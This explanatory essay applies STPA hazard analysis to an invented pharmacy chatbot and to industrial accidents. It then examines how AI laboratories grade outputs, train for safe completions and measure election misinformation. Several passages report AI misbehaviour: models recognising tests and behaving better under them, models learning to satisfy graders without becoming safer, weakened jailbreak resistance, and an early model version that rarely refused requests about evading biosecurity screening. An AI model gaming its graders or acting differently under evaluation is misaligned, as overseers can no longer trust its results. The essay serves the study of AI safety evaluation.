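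The pharmacy could treat information about lethal doses similarly. Its hazard might be "the service gives exact lethal doses to people whose professional role it has not checked [L-1]". It would give these figures to doctors with verified accounts, and tell a worried parent whether to call an ambulance. The two aims may still conflict, which is common in engineering. Train doors must stay shut when the train is not at a platform, but they must open in an emergency even then, so Leveson's example constraint includes an exception for emergencies.

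This solution depends on knowing something about the recipient. A nurse and a poisoner can send an anonymous chatbot the same question, and the developer may be able to control little except the reply. The developer must then either withhold the information from both or give it to both. Either choice can lead to a loss in the worst case, and the definition of a hazard does not determine which is better. In Leveson's view, stakeholders agree on the set of hazards that is important to avoid, and no set is right or wrong.

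## Causal scenarios: how a system reaches an unsafe state

Once analysts have listed the hazards, they know which states to prevent but not how the system could reach them. They work this out in the other three steps of STPA by diagramming who controls what, identifying when each command or decision would be unsafe, and explaining how that could happen.

### Drawing the control structure

The diagram, called a control structure, joins many control loops like the one between an air traffic controller and a pilot. Leveson and Thomas put whoever has the most authority at the top. Arrows pointing down stand for control actions and arrows pointing up for feedback. A box can be a person, a program, a team or a government agency. Many boxes are in the middle, such as an aircraft's automation, which takes commands from the crew and commands the brakes.

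Analysts first assign each controller responsibilities that together should enforce the safety constraints. Then they work out what information each controller needs and which feedback could provide it. For example, an automatic brake controller that has to pulse the brakes in a skid must be able to detect a skid, so it might need the wheel speeds.

A simple control structure for the pharmacy chain might look like this, from top to bottom:

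| Controller | Directs | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The chain's management | Set rules, order changes | Incident reports, inspections |
| The chain's management | Pharmacists and assistant | Set procedures, suspend the assistant | Complaints, sales figures |
| Pharmacists | Assistant | Correct an answer, take over a conversation | None |
| Assistant | Customers | Recommend a dose, pass the conversation to a pharmacist | What customers type |

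The third row has a gap, because the pharmacists are supposed to correct the assistant but nobody shows them its conversations. Google engineers, who use STPA to prevent service outages, often find gaps like this. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a diagram with only four boxes in which the team immediately noticed that one controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions. In his experience, software developers think carefully about how a program will issue commands but much less about how it will learn the effects of those commands.

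An arrow in a control structure doesn't imply obedience, so the last row can show an assistant controlling a parent even though it can't command the parent to do anything. Pilots, for example, sometimes have good reason to disobey air traffic control. Leveson and Thomas add that mistakes about who controls whom seldom change the results much. If analysts mistake a control action for feedback, they will usually find the same problem one step later, when they consider what happens if that feedback is missing or late.

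The diagram leaves out physical layout. It doesn't normally show that two tanks stand next to each other or how a fire could spread between them, so engineers need other ways to find those dangers.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The controller may fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal takeoff, start braking too long after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. They treat braking too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, as a variant of the second type.

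The pharmacy's analysts could go through the same four types for the assistant's action of passing a conversation to a pharmacist:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant answers a dosage question itself, without passing it on, when nobody has checked the patient's age | H-1 |
| Given | The assistant passes on an urgent question when no pharmacist is on duty | H-2 |
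| Mistimed or out of order | The assistant recommends a dose first and passes the question on afterwards, when nobody has checked the patient's age | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The assistant takes the conversation back before the pharmacist has asked about the patient's weight | H-1 |

H-1 is the hazard that the service recommends a dose without establishing that it suits the patient. H-2 wasn't on the chain's original list. Leveson and Thomas say an important unsafe control action with no matching hazard may mean that a hazard is missing, so the analysts would go back and add H-2, perhaps worded as "the service leaves a customer without urgently needed advice [L-1, L-3]". A chain that had considered only bad answers might never have noticed this hazard.

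Every entry has to include the context in which the action is unsafe, because engineers wouldn't build an action into the system if it were always unsafe. Recommending the adult dose, for example, is unsafe only for some patients.

Analysts also keep an unsafe control action on the list even if there is already a safeguard against it. For example, pilots can brake by hand when the automatic brakes don't engage, but in the worst case they notice too late. Engineers would want the automatic brakes to work even if pilots always noticed in time.

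According to Leveson and Thomas, the four types are provably complete, but this claim covers only the types, and analysts still have to think of the contexts. *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024), a NASA presentation, calls hazard analysis a "guided human enumeration", and this applies to STPA as much as to older methods. For example, the table's first row is useful only if someone realises that customers buy medicine for other people.

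### Loss scenarios and constraints

Analysts next write loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller would take an unsafe control action, and Leveson and Thomas suggest four general reasons. The controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, or have an incorrect model of the situation.

Suppose the assistant answers a question about a child's dose when it should have passed the question to a pharmacist. The server that checks ages may have failed. The assistant's instructions may mention handovers only for questions about side effects. Management may have ordered fewer handovers to save the pharmacists' time. Or the assistant may be using the parent's age from the customer's account.

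Other scenarios explain why a safe control action has no effect. For example, the assistant may correctly pass the question on, but to a queue that nobody watches at night. Analysts interested in security can also consider whether an attacker could cause any of these situations, such as by changing the instructions.

Analysts can turn an unsafe control action into a constraint by inverting it, as they do with a hazard, and they can then use the scenarios to write more specific requirements. Each entry carries a reference to the one it came from:

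| Entry | Content | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L-1 | Someone dies or is injured | Stakeholders |
| Hazard H-1 | The service recommends a dose without establishing that it suits the patient | L-1 |
| Unsafe control action UCA-1 | The assistant answers a dosage question itself when nobody has checked the patient's age | H-1 |
| Constraint C-1 | The assistant must pass on dosage questions when nobody has checked the patient's age | UCA-1 |
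| Loss scenario S-1 | The assistant uses the account holder's age, but the medicine is for a child | UCA-1 |
| Requirement R-1 | The website must ask who will take the medicine | S-1 |

If someone later wants to remove the question because it puts customers off, the engineers can follow the references from R-1 back to L-1 and see why the question is there. The references don't show that R-1 is sufficient. A parent in a hurry may click the wrong answer, which would be another scenario.

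### The explosion at Moerdijk

Engineers who think of an accident as a chain of events look for a link they can break. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain why they are no longer satisfied with analysing outages this way. One problem is that the analyst has to choose where the chain starts, which could be when the servers go offline, when somebody changes a limit, when a programmer introduces a bug, or when the company first decides to automate some maintenance. Another is that the chain doesn't include a hazardous state before the accident, so the system seems to be operating normally until the last event, when there is hardly any time to react.

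Barriers can also disable one another, as they did in the 2014 accident at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, which Leveson analyses in detail. Workers were restarting the plant after a brief shutdown to replace the catalyst pellets in a reactor. They warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the pellets and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose above its maximum level. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant disposes of excess gas, to keep the liquid out.

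Now the gas couldn't get out either. The heating continued, the reaction sped up, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. The reactor exploded, and the blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite it.

The protection system and the relief valves all worked as designed, and an engineer who tested each separately could have passed them all. An STPA team would instead have asked when closing the outlet could be unsafe. One answer is when the reactor is producing gas faster than the relief devices can release it.

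The operators turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot. Leveson explains this apparent mistake by what they knew. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant, and its control system, set up for normal operation, gave them little or no help. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots. The operators couldn't see how quickly the temperature was rising, and they thought the reactor was warming up too slowly. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a startup, so these didn't worry them.

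They were following work instructions written by operators who lacked the necessary experience, and no safety expert had reviewed those instructions. The instructions left out the nitrogen flow, which the designers also considered unimportant.

Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but nobody had repeated the tests after the composition of the catalyst changed. Similar incidents had also occurred at other Shell plants, without an explosion. Leveson asks whether this information ever reached the company's safety records, and whether the designers at Moerdijk looked for it. The accident report doesn't answer these questions.

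Regulatory oversight was another control loop with poor feedback. Partly because they had limited resources, the regulators relied on companies to find their own shortcomings. At annual inspections, they checked that Shell had the right documented procedures and made a few spot checks on whether staff used them. They didn't notice, or didn't react, when Shell departed from its own safety management system.

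The case shows how much a control structure can explain, but it is weaker evidence that STPA would have prevented the explosion. Leveson already knew what had gone wrong, and most of her facts come from the Dutch Safety Board. Its investigators wrote from a failure point of view, although she credits them with going well beyond a list of failures. An STPA team before the accident would have had reason to ask what would happen if the operators were wrong about the catalyst. But the team might have shared the operators' belief, and only a chemical test could have corrected it.

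### Comparisons with older methods

In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas claimed that in every evaluation STPA had found all the causes that older methods found, and many others, at a much lower cost. In 2026, Leveson was more cautious about comparisons with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the usual method in the chemical industry. She wrote that there had been very few scientific comparisons, and that the published ones often used simple examples and tended to pit HAZOP experts against people new to STPA.

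A HAZOP team goes through a plant's design part by part. For each part, the team combines standard guide words, such as "no", with properties such as flow or pressure, and asks what would happen if, for example, there were no flow. HAZOP therefore already covers more than broken components.

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Faisal Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison. It examined a fertilizer plant's system for removing carbon dioxide. A HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation, and independent reviewers had looked for gaps in the results. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. A second team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before it started operating and knowing nothing about the fire. Both teams included people with more than ten years' experience of their method.

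The HAZOP team produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, automatic shutdowns and procedures. But it missed a requirement to cut off the seal gas when a unit called the methanator shuts down, and this omission contributed to the fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant made afterwards. It also found missing or unsafe logic in the automation, possible conflicts between commands from different controllers, and untested assumptions about operators. Both teams found problems such as blocked valves. The STPA team had less than half as many people, took less than half the time, and knew the plant less well.

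This is impressive, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire, so STPA could not do worse on that point. A fairer test would cover many plants, including some where a HAZOP had found a serious flaw, and check whether an STPA team found it too. Leveson also doesn't report how many of the 436 actions the STPA team would have recommended. Without that number, the study can show that STPA found important things HAZOP missed, but not that it would be safe to stop using HAZOP.

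John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, was one of the study's four authors, according to MIT's list of STPA publications. He also co-wrote two evaluations with regulators. In the first, from 2021, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned STPA and used it to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The second, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), summarises the benefits and limitations that specialists from several aviation authorities and NASA identified after trying the method on real systems. The evidence would be stronger if some of it came from people with no stake in STPA, although an advocate's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and a new method needs experts to teach it.

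### Google's outages

Google's engineers traditionally gave each service an "error budget", an amount of failure they would accept. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say this doesn't work for losses that must never happen, such as leaks of private data, which is one reason Google adopted STPA.

One example is a program that monitors how much computing capacity Google's internal services use and reduces the quotas of those that seem to have too much. The obvious unsafe control action is to reduce a quota below what the service needs. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to the program's calculations but less to the usage figures it received. In 2021, the usage figure for one critical service was much too low, and the program scheduled a drastic cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could stop a mistaken cut, but nobody received a warning about this one. The cut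 took effect and caused a major outage.

The system had been in a hazardous state for weeks, so there was plenty of time to prevent the loss. A chain-of-events account would include the same wrong figure and the same cut, but STPA also gives analysts a reason to look for the missing warning before anything has gone wrong.

The numbers for Google's pilot come from a 2021 paper by Falzone and Thomas. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found defects. Knowing about these defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made after the incidents, when it is easier to see how they could have been prevented.

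Google has since used the method much more widely. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) says that one of the workshop's instructors had spent five years applying STPA, and a related method for investigating accidents, to dozens of critical internal systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google has found hundreds of scenarios and dealt with them before they caused an outage, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. Small analyses can take even less work. Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, needed about 50 hours in total over four months to analyse a program that selects training materials for staff.

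These figures show that STPA is practical for a large software company and that the company's engineers think the results are worth acting on. The figures don't measure how many outages STPA has prevented. Some of the hundreds of scenarios would probably never have happened, and Google's usual reviews might have caught others.

### Skill and likelihood

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Holthaus found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. Participants had trouble learning the right level of detail. Perhaps an even bigger problem was that each of the seven participants modelled a completely different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful feedback. A later three-day workshop covered all the steps, but only about half of those registered came. Most participants enjoyed the course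 but never tried STPA on their own systems. In response, Google began developing short recorded lessons with homework, hoping that engineers would have a partial analysis ready before an expert joined them.

Talent and money don't guarantee good results either. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a US audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. Its engineers were experienced and highly educated, but the project wasn't producing what its sponsors expected. The auditors checked the work against SAE International's STPA standard to help decide whether the project should continue, change course or pause. The audit came about partly because an influential insider happened to know STPA.

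Differences in analysts' skill make the evidence on STPA harder to interpret. When a team using STPA misses something, the method's supporters can say that the team did the analysis badly, and they may be right. But if they explain every poor result this way, no comparison could count against the method. Standards help because reviewers can use them to judge whether an analysis was competent before they know how it turned out.

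STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, so analysts list a scenario regardless of how likely it is. They can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but among hundreds of scenarios, dozens may be deadly and so rank equally. In a 2021 MIT thesis, Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo propose ranking scenarios by how effective the available countermeasures are, which avoids guessing how often software will misbehave. However, a scenario with weak countermeasures can be so rare that engineers should spend their time on something else.

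Some industries combine the approaches. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) gives aircraft makers guidance that adds STPA to the standard safety assessment for civil aircraft, which includes estimates of how often parts will fail. The nuclear regulator's staff likewise saw STPA as a complement to their existing work. Engineers can use STPA to find a missing requirement, such as the one at the fertilizer plant, and failure rates to decide how many spare pumps to install.

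## Harmful outputs: how AI laboratories score and train for safety

AI laboratories have to decide whether each new model is good enough, so they want a number for comparing it with earlier models. STPA doesn't provide one. Laboratories mostly get it by grading what the model writes.

### From a written policy to a rate

A laboratory first writes a policy on what its models must not produce and divides it into categories, such as harassment and sexual content. It collects prompts for each category and has the model answer them. A grader, often another AI model, decides whether each answer breaks the policy, and the laboratory reports the share of answers that pass. If a model answers 1,000 prompts about harassment and the grader marks 30 answers as violations, the score is 97%.

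OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, follows this pattern. An answer passes OpenAI's main content metric, "not_unsafe", if it contains nothing that the relevant policy disallows. It doesn't have to help anyone, so a polite refusal normally passes. The pharmacy assistant's answer giving an adult dose for a small child would also pass.

The categories sort text by subject, and laboratories sometimes redraw them to make the measurements tidier. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged "hate" with "harassment" because the two overlapped, and renamed "violence" to "gore" to distinguish it from requests for help with violent crimes. AILuminate's "hazards" are also content categories. An analyst who wanted to turn "hate" into a safety constraint would first have to decide which system must not do what, and to whom.

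The score also depends heavily on the prompts. OpenAI's models did so well on its older "Standard" prompts that there was little left to measure. OpenAI now uses conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. It warns that error rates on this set don't represent average use.

Choosing prompts this way can make a new model look safer than its predecessor when it isn't. If an old and a new model each fail on 5% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 95% on a test made up only of the old model's failures. OpenAI's test is less extreme. The GPT-5.6 models scored about the same as their predecessors on everything except gore, so the effect was either small or hid a slight decline in safety.

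A grader applies the policy it is given, so the same reply can be harmful under one company's policy and acceptable under another's. For example, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates two open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that classify content according to a written policy the developer supplies.

OpenAI tests the model without system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it, to check that the model behaves well enough by itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shows why this is useful. SecureBio tested several versions of an OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. In a test about evading screening, an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests, while every version with full production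 safeguards refused all of them.

A test of the finished product would have missed this weakness, which OpenAI corrected after SecureBio reported it. But the production safeguards blocked this help throughout, so someone who saw only the model's result could have wrongly concluded that the public would be able to get it.

Since a laboratory can raise its not_unsafe score by making the model refuse more, it also needs to measure unnecessary refusals. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on benign requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the same model with two different sets of safeguards. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, which has the more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity,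 and the results were mixed compared with the previous Mythos model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots both kinds of error on one chart. Compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and was more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI found it less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental warnings. These results can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, because each company uses its own policy, prompts and grader.

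### What 86,000 violations would mean

OpenAI simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, to estimate how often it would break the policy in ordinary use. Tests with difficult prompts don't measure this. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. The conversations contained no images or other media and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by the model would violate the harassment policy.

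For a billion turns, this comes to:

8.6 ÷ 100,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 86,000

So OpenAI could expect a grader to find harassment in about 86,000 of a billion replies. Fewer might reach users, because the forecast doesn't account for safeguards outside the model.

The number of losses could be much lower or higher than 86,000, because the grader would count each of these replies as one violation, however many losses it caused. One reply might be a rude joke about a friend who would enjoy it, and another might be an insult that a teenager copies and sends to a classmate every day for a month.

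The grader can also be wrong, which matters a lot when violations are so rare. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 20,000, those mistakes would account for about 50,000 of the 86,000. It could miss real violations too. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour.

OpenAI tested its method by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and comparing the results with the rates in actual use. The median error was a factor of 1.2. With an error of that size, the harassment figure could be anywhere from about 72,000 to 103,000. This test can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes equally in simulated and real conversations. The simulation also can't show how a new model would change the course of a conversation, because GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier replies.

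These forecasts are probably more useful for comparing two models than for counting violations, because some errors affect both models equally. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI concluded that the increase in sexual content didn't materially change the model's overall risk.

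In a billion turns, the changes amount to about 200,000 more violations involving sexual content and 100,000 fewer involving mental health. The new model is not necessarily less safe, even though the total went up. An adult who reads an explicit story may lose nothing, while a single bad reply to a suicidal user might contribute to a death. OpenAI needs to judge the losses from each kind of violation to decide which change matters more.

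These were the only two changes that OpenAI found statistically significant, and its test was lenient. It accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and didn't adjust for the number of categories. If none of ten categories had really changed, about one might still look significant.

Comparing figures from different system cards is even riskier. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. The July figure of 8.6 is about 80% lower, but OpenAI had changed its simulation methods significantly in between, so the two figures don't show whether the models improved.

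### Rewarding safe completions

Graders can also help train a model. OpenAI used to train the models behind ChatGPT mainly to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the problem with this approach by comparing two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

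With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an alternative, which is to judge the answer instead of the request. In the first of two training stages, the developers give a model a prompt together with the safety policy for that category, and record its reasoning and answer. They discard unsafe answers and train the model on the rest without the policy in the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy even when it isn't supplied. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational details, or refuse with a brief reason and alternatives.

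The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. One grader gives each answer a safety score *s* between 0 (a severe or definite violation) and 1 (full compliance). Another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something safe. The following scores, invented for illustration, show how the formula works for a risky request:

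| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions that severely violate the policy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer that partly violates the policy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Safe redirection with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores gives the complete instructions a score of 0, however helpful they are. Adding the scores would give the instructions 1.0, almost as much as the 1.1 for a bare refusal.

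The formula is less strict about minor violations. In the table, the partly violating answer gets a higher reward than the bare refusal, so training moves the model toward the desired behavior only if the model also produces the redirection. The detailed answer would get a higher reward than the redirection if its safety score were above 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the reward allows some trade-off between the two.

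Both graders judge only the prompt and the final answer, so they can't take into account who will use the answer or what happens afterwards unless the user mentions it.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy disallows "meaningful facilitation", meaning answers that would make it materially easier to do harm. For example, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no practical instructions. If a user shows harmful intent, such as by saying that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

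This is close to Ladkin's preferred definition of a hazard, except that an AI grader estimates from the text alone how much easier an answer makes it to commit a crime.

The researchers tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The second pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with safe completions. The second comparison is more realistic, but it is less conclusive because the two models also differ in many other ways.

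The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every prompt four times. More than half the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the others covered erotic content, hate speech and private information. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning that the user's purpose was unclear. An AI grader then labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and safe answers also received a helpfulness score from 1 to 4.

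In the first pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same for benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for illicit help. In the second pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

Helpfulness also improved, by more than a point on malicious prompts in the first pair. Part of this gain comes from the researchers' scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer that explains the risks without helping with the task scores 2. Still, such an explanation may be useful to a user with an innocent purpose, and the researchers say their classifier labeled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious.

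The unsafe answers that remained were also less severe. The researchers tried 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless. A grader that didn't see OpenAI's policy rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. It considered how bad the harm could be and how likely it was, as a risk assessment would, but without information about the people or safeguards involved.

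The researchers also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers, without knowing which model had written which and without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
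| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The human reviews are the best evidence that the method does more than raise scores from OpenAI's AI graders. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower in the controlled pair, and half as high for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. But reviewers still rated about one in ten answers from the better models unsafe or borderline unsafe. Like the AI graders, they judged text, so the study provides no direct evidence about whether anyone came to harm.

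### From single replies to conversations and actions

In its standard tests, OpenAI used to grade only the last reply in a fixed conversation. This can miss problems that develop slowly, such as a user becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. By the time of GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026, OpenAI was also running simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user responds to each of the model's replies and tries to draw out bad ones, and the grader checks every reply.

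The resulting score is the share of messages that comply with the policy, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. Suppose 99% of replies comply and each conversation contains 20 of them. If violations are independent, the chance that a conversation contains none is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so almost one conversation in five would contain at least one. In practice, violations may cluster in a few conversations, in which case fewer users would see any, but those who did would see several.

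In September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI renamed its main metric "safe completion rate". A response still passes if the policy doesn't disallow it. Unlike the training reward, the metric doesn't include helpfulness, though its new name suggests that it does. More importantly, OpenAI now describes the metric as covering the model's actions as well as its words.

OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. Someone might complain about a colleague, ask when the office closes, and later ask which weapons are legal to carry. Each message could be innocent, but together they may be a reason to worry. The model has to notice the pattern and try to calm the situation. The test partly covers STPA's first type of unsafe control action, in which a controller fails to do something necessary.

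OpenAI ran the same tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. With it, Astra improved significantly on all the test sets. The warning signs may come from conversations the model would not otherwise use, so these results reflect part of the product as well as the model.

Tests for users under 18 also depend on more than the text of a reply. OpenAI's policies set stricter limits for teenagers on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance, so a reply that is acceptable for an adult can violate the policies for a 15-year-old. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. A well-formed hazard for an information service should relate an answer to its recipient, and these rules do. Applying them, however, depends on whether OpenAI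 knows or correctly predicts the user's age.

A grader that reads only an agent's final message can miss harmful actions the agent took earlier, such as sending fraudulent emails. OpenAI therefore also scores what Astra does in difficult scenarios, including chats in which it can act through connected services. It found that Astra was better than its predecessor at recognising potential harm in these scenarios and avoiding harmful actions. This kind of test comes closest to STPA, because an agent's action is a control action. But the grader compares the action with a policy, while an STPA analyst would trace it to a hazard and a loss.

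Later releases kept most of this approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, includes safe-completion tests, separate tests for under-18s and simulated conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, also includes the tests of agents' actions. Anthropic's November card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also has separate chapters on harmlessness and the safety of agents.

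Progress on safety isn't steady. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found two new models in its November release had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

### The case for measuring outputs

Outputs are far more numerous than losses and much easier to observe, because losses may happen months later and have several causes. At OpenAI's forecast rate, a sample of 100,000 replies would contain about nine harassment violations, give or take three. A sample of a million would contain about 86, give or take nine, which is precise enough to detect a large change. If, for illustration, one violation in a thousand led to a serious loss, OpenAI would need 100 million replies to find about nine losses, and it would have to discover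 what happened after each of the roughly 8,600 violations among them.

Laboratories can compare two models under equal conditions by giving them the same prompts, and can do so before release, when there are no losses to count. Analysts can also use STPA before release to find dangers that nobody has thought to write prompts for, but it doesn't measure how often a model will do something.

Training may be the strongest reason to judge safety by a model's outputs. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each answer the model produces, and developers can't wait to see whether an answer hurt someone before scoring it. OpenAI's controlled experiment suggests that grading answers can make a real difference.

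A model trained on graders' scores may learn to satisfy the graders without becoming much safer. Human reviewers who don't see the policy are a useful check on this. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. Simulations based on real conversations may reduce this problem because they look more like ordinary use, but they can't rule it out.

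Engineers can both grade outputs and analyse hazards. The pharmacy's constraint C-1 requires the assistant to refer dosage questions to someone else when nobody has checked the patient's age. The chain could use C-1 as its written policy, collect a thousand dosage questions that don't mention an age, and count how often the assistant answers them itself.

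## One assistant answering voters' questions, described in both ways

The pharmacy assistant is invented, but a polite, harmless-looking reply from a real chatbot can also do damage. Voting rules in the United States, for example, differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. *AI and Elections*, a study by the US nonprofit States United, warns that a voter who gets an answer for the wrong year or state can miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

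### The October test

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) give the main account of the tests in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The firm took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The questions concerned 63 close races for Congress and governor, and covered candidates, likely winners and voting rules. From September, the firm also asked four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas.

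In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics stated something wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

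Microsoft, which develops Copilot, may have prepared less than some of its competitors. Bernard (2026) compared the companies' plans in June in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, and Microsoft did not appear to have updated its own for this election.

Other tests also found problems, but their error rates differ. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states in June. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and about 16% more were incomplete or unclear. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found most answers about voting accurate 92 to 95% of the time. States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) reports error rates of 7 to 8% in a first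 round of tests in fall 2025 and zero in a second round in 2026.

The tests used different questions and products, and de la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states where they expected more outdated answers, such as those with recent rule changes or lawsuits. None of these figures is therefore a general error rate for chatbots on voting.

### A wrong deadline in a content-safety test

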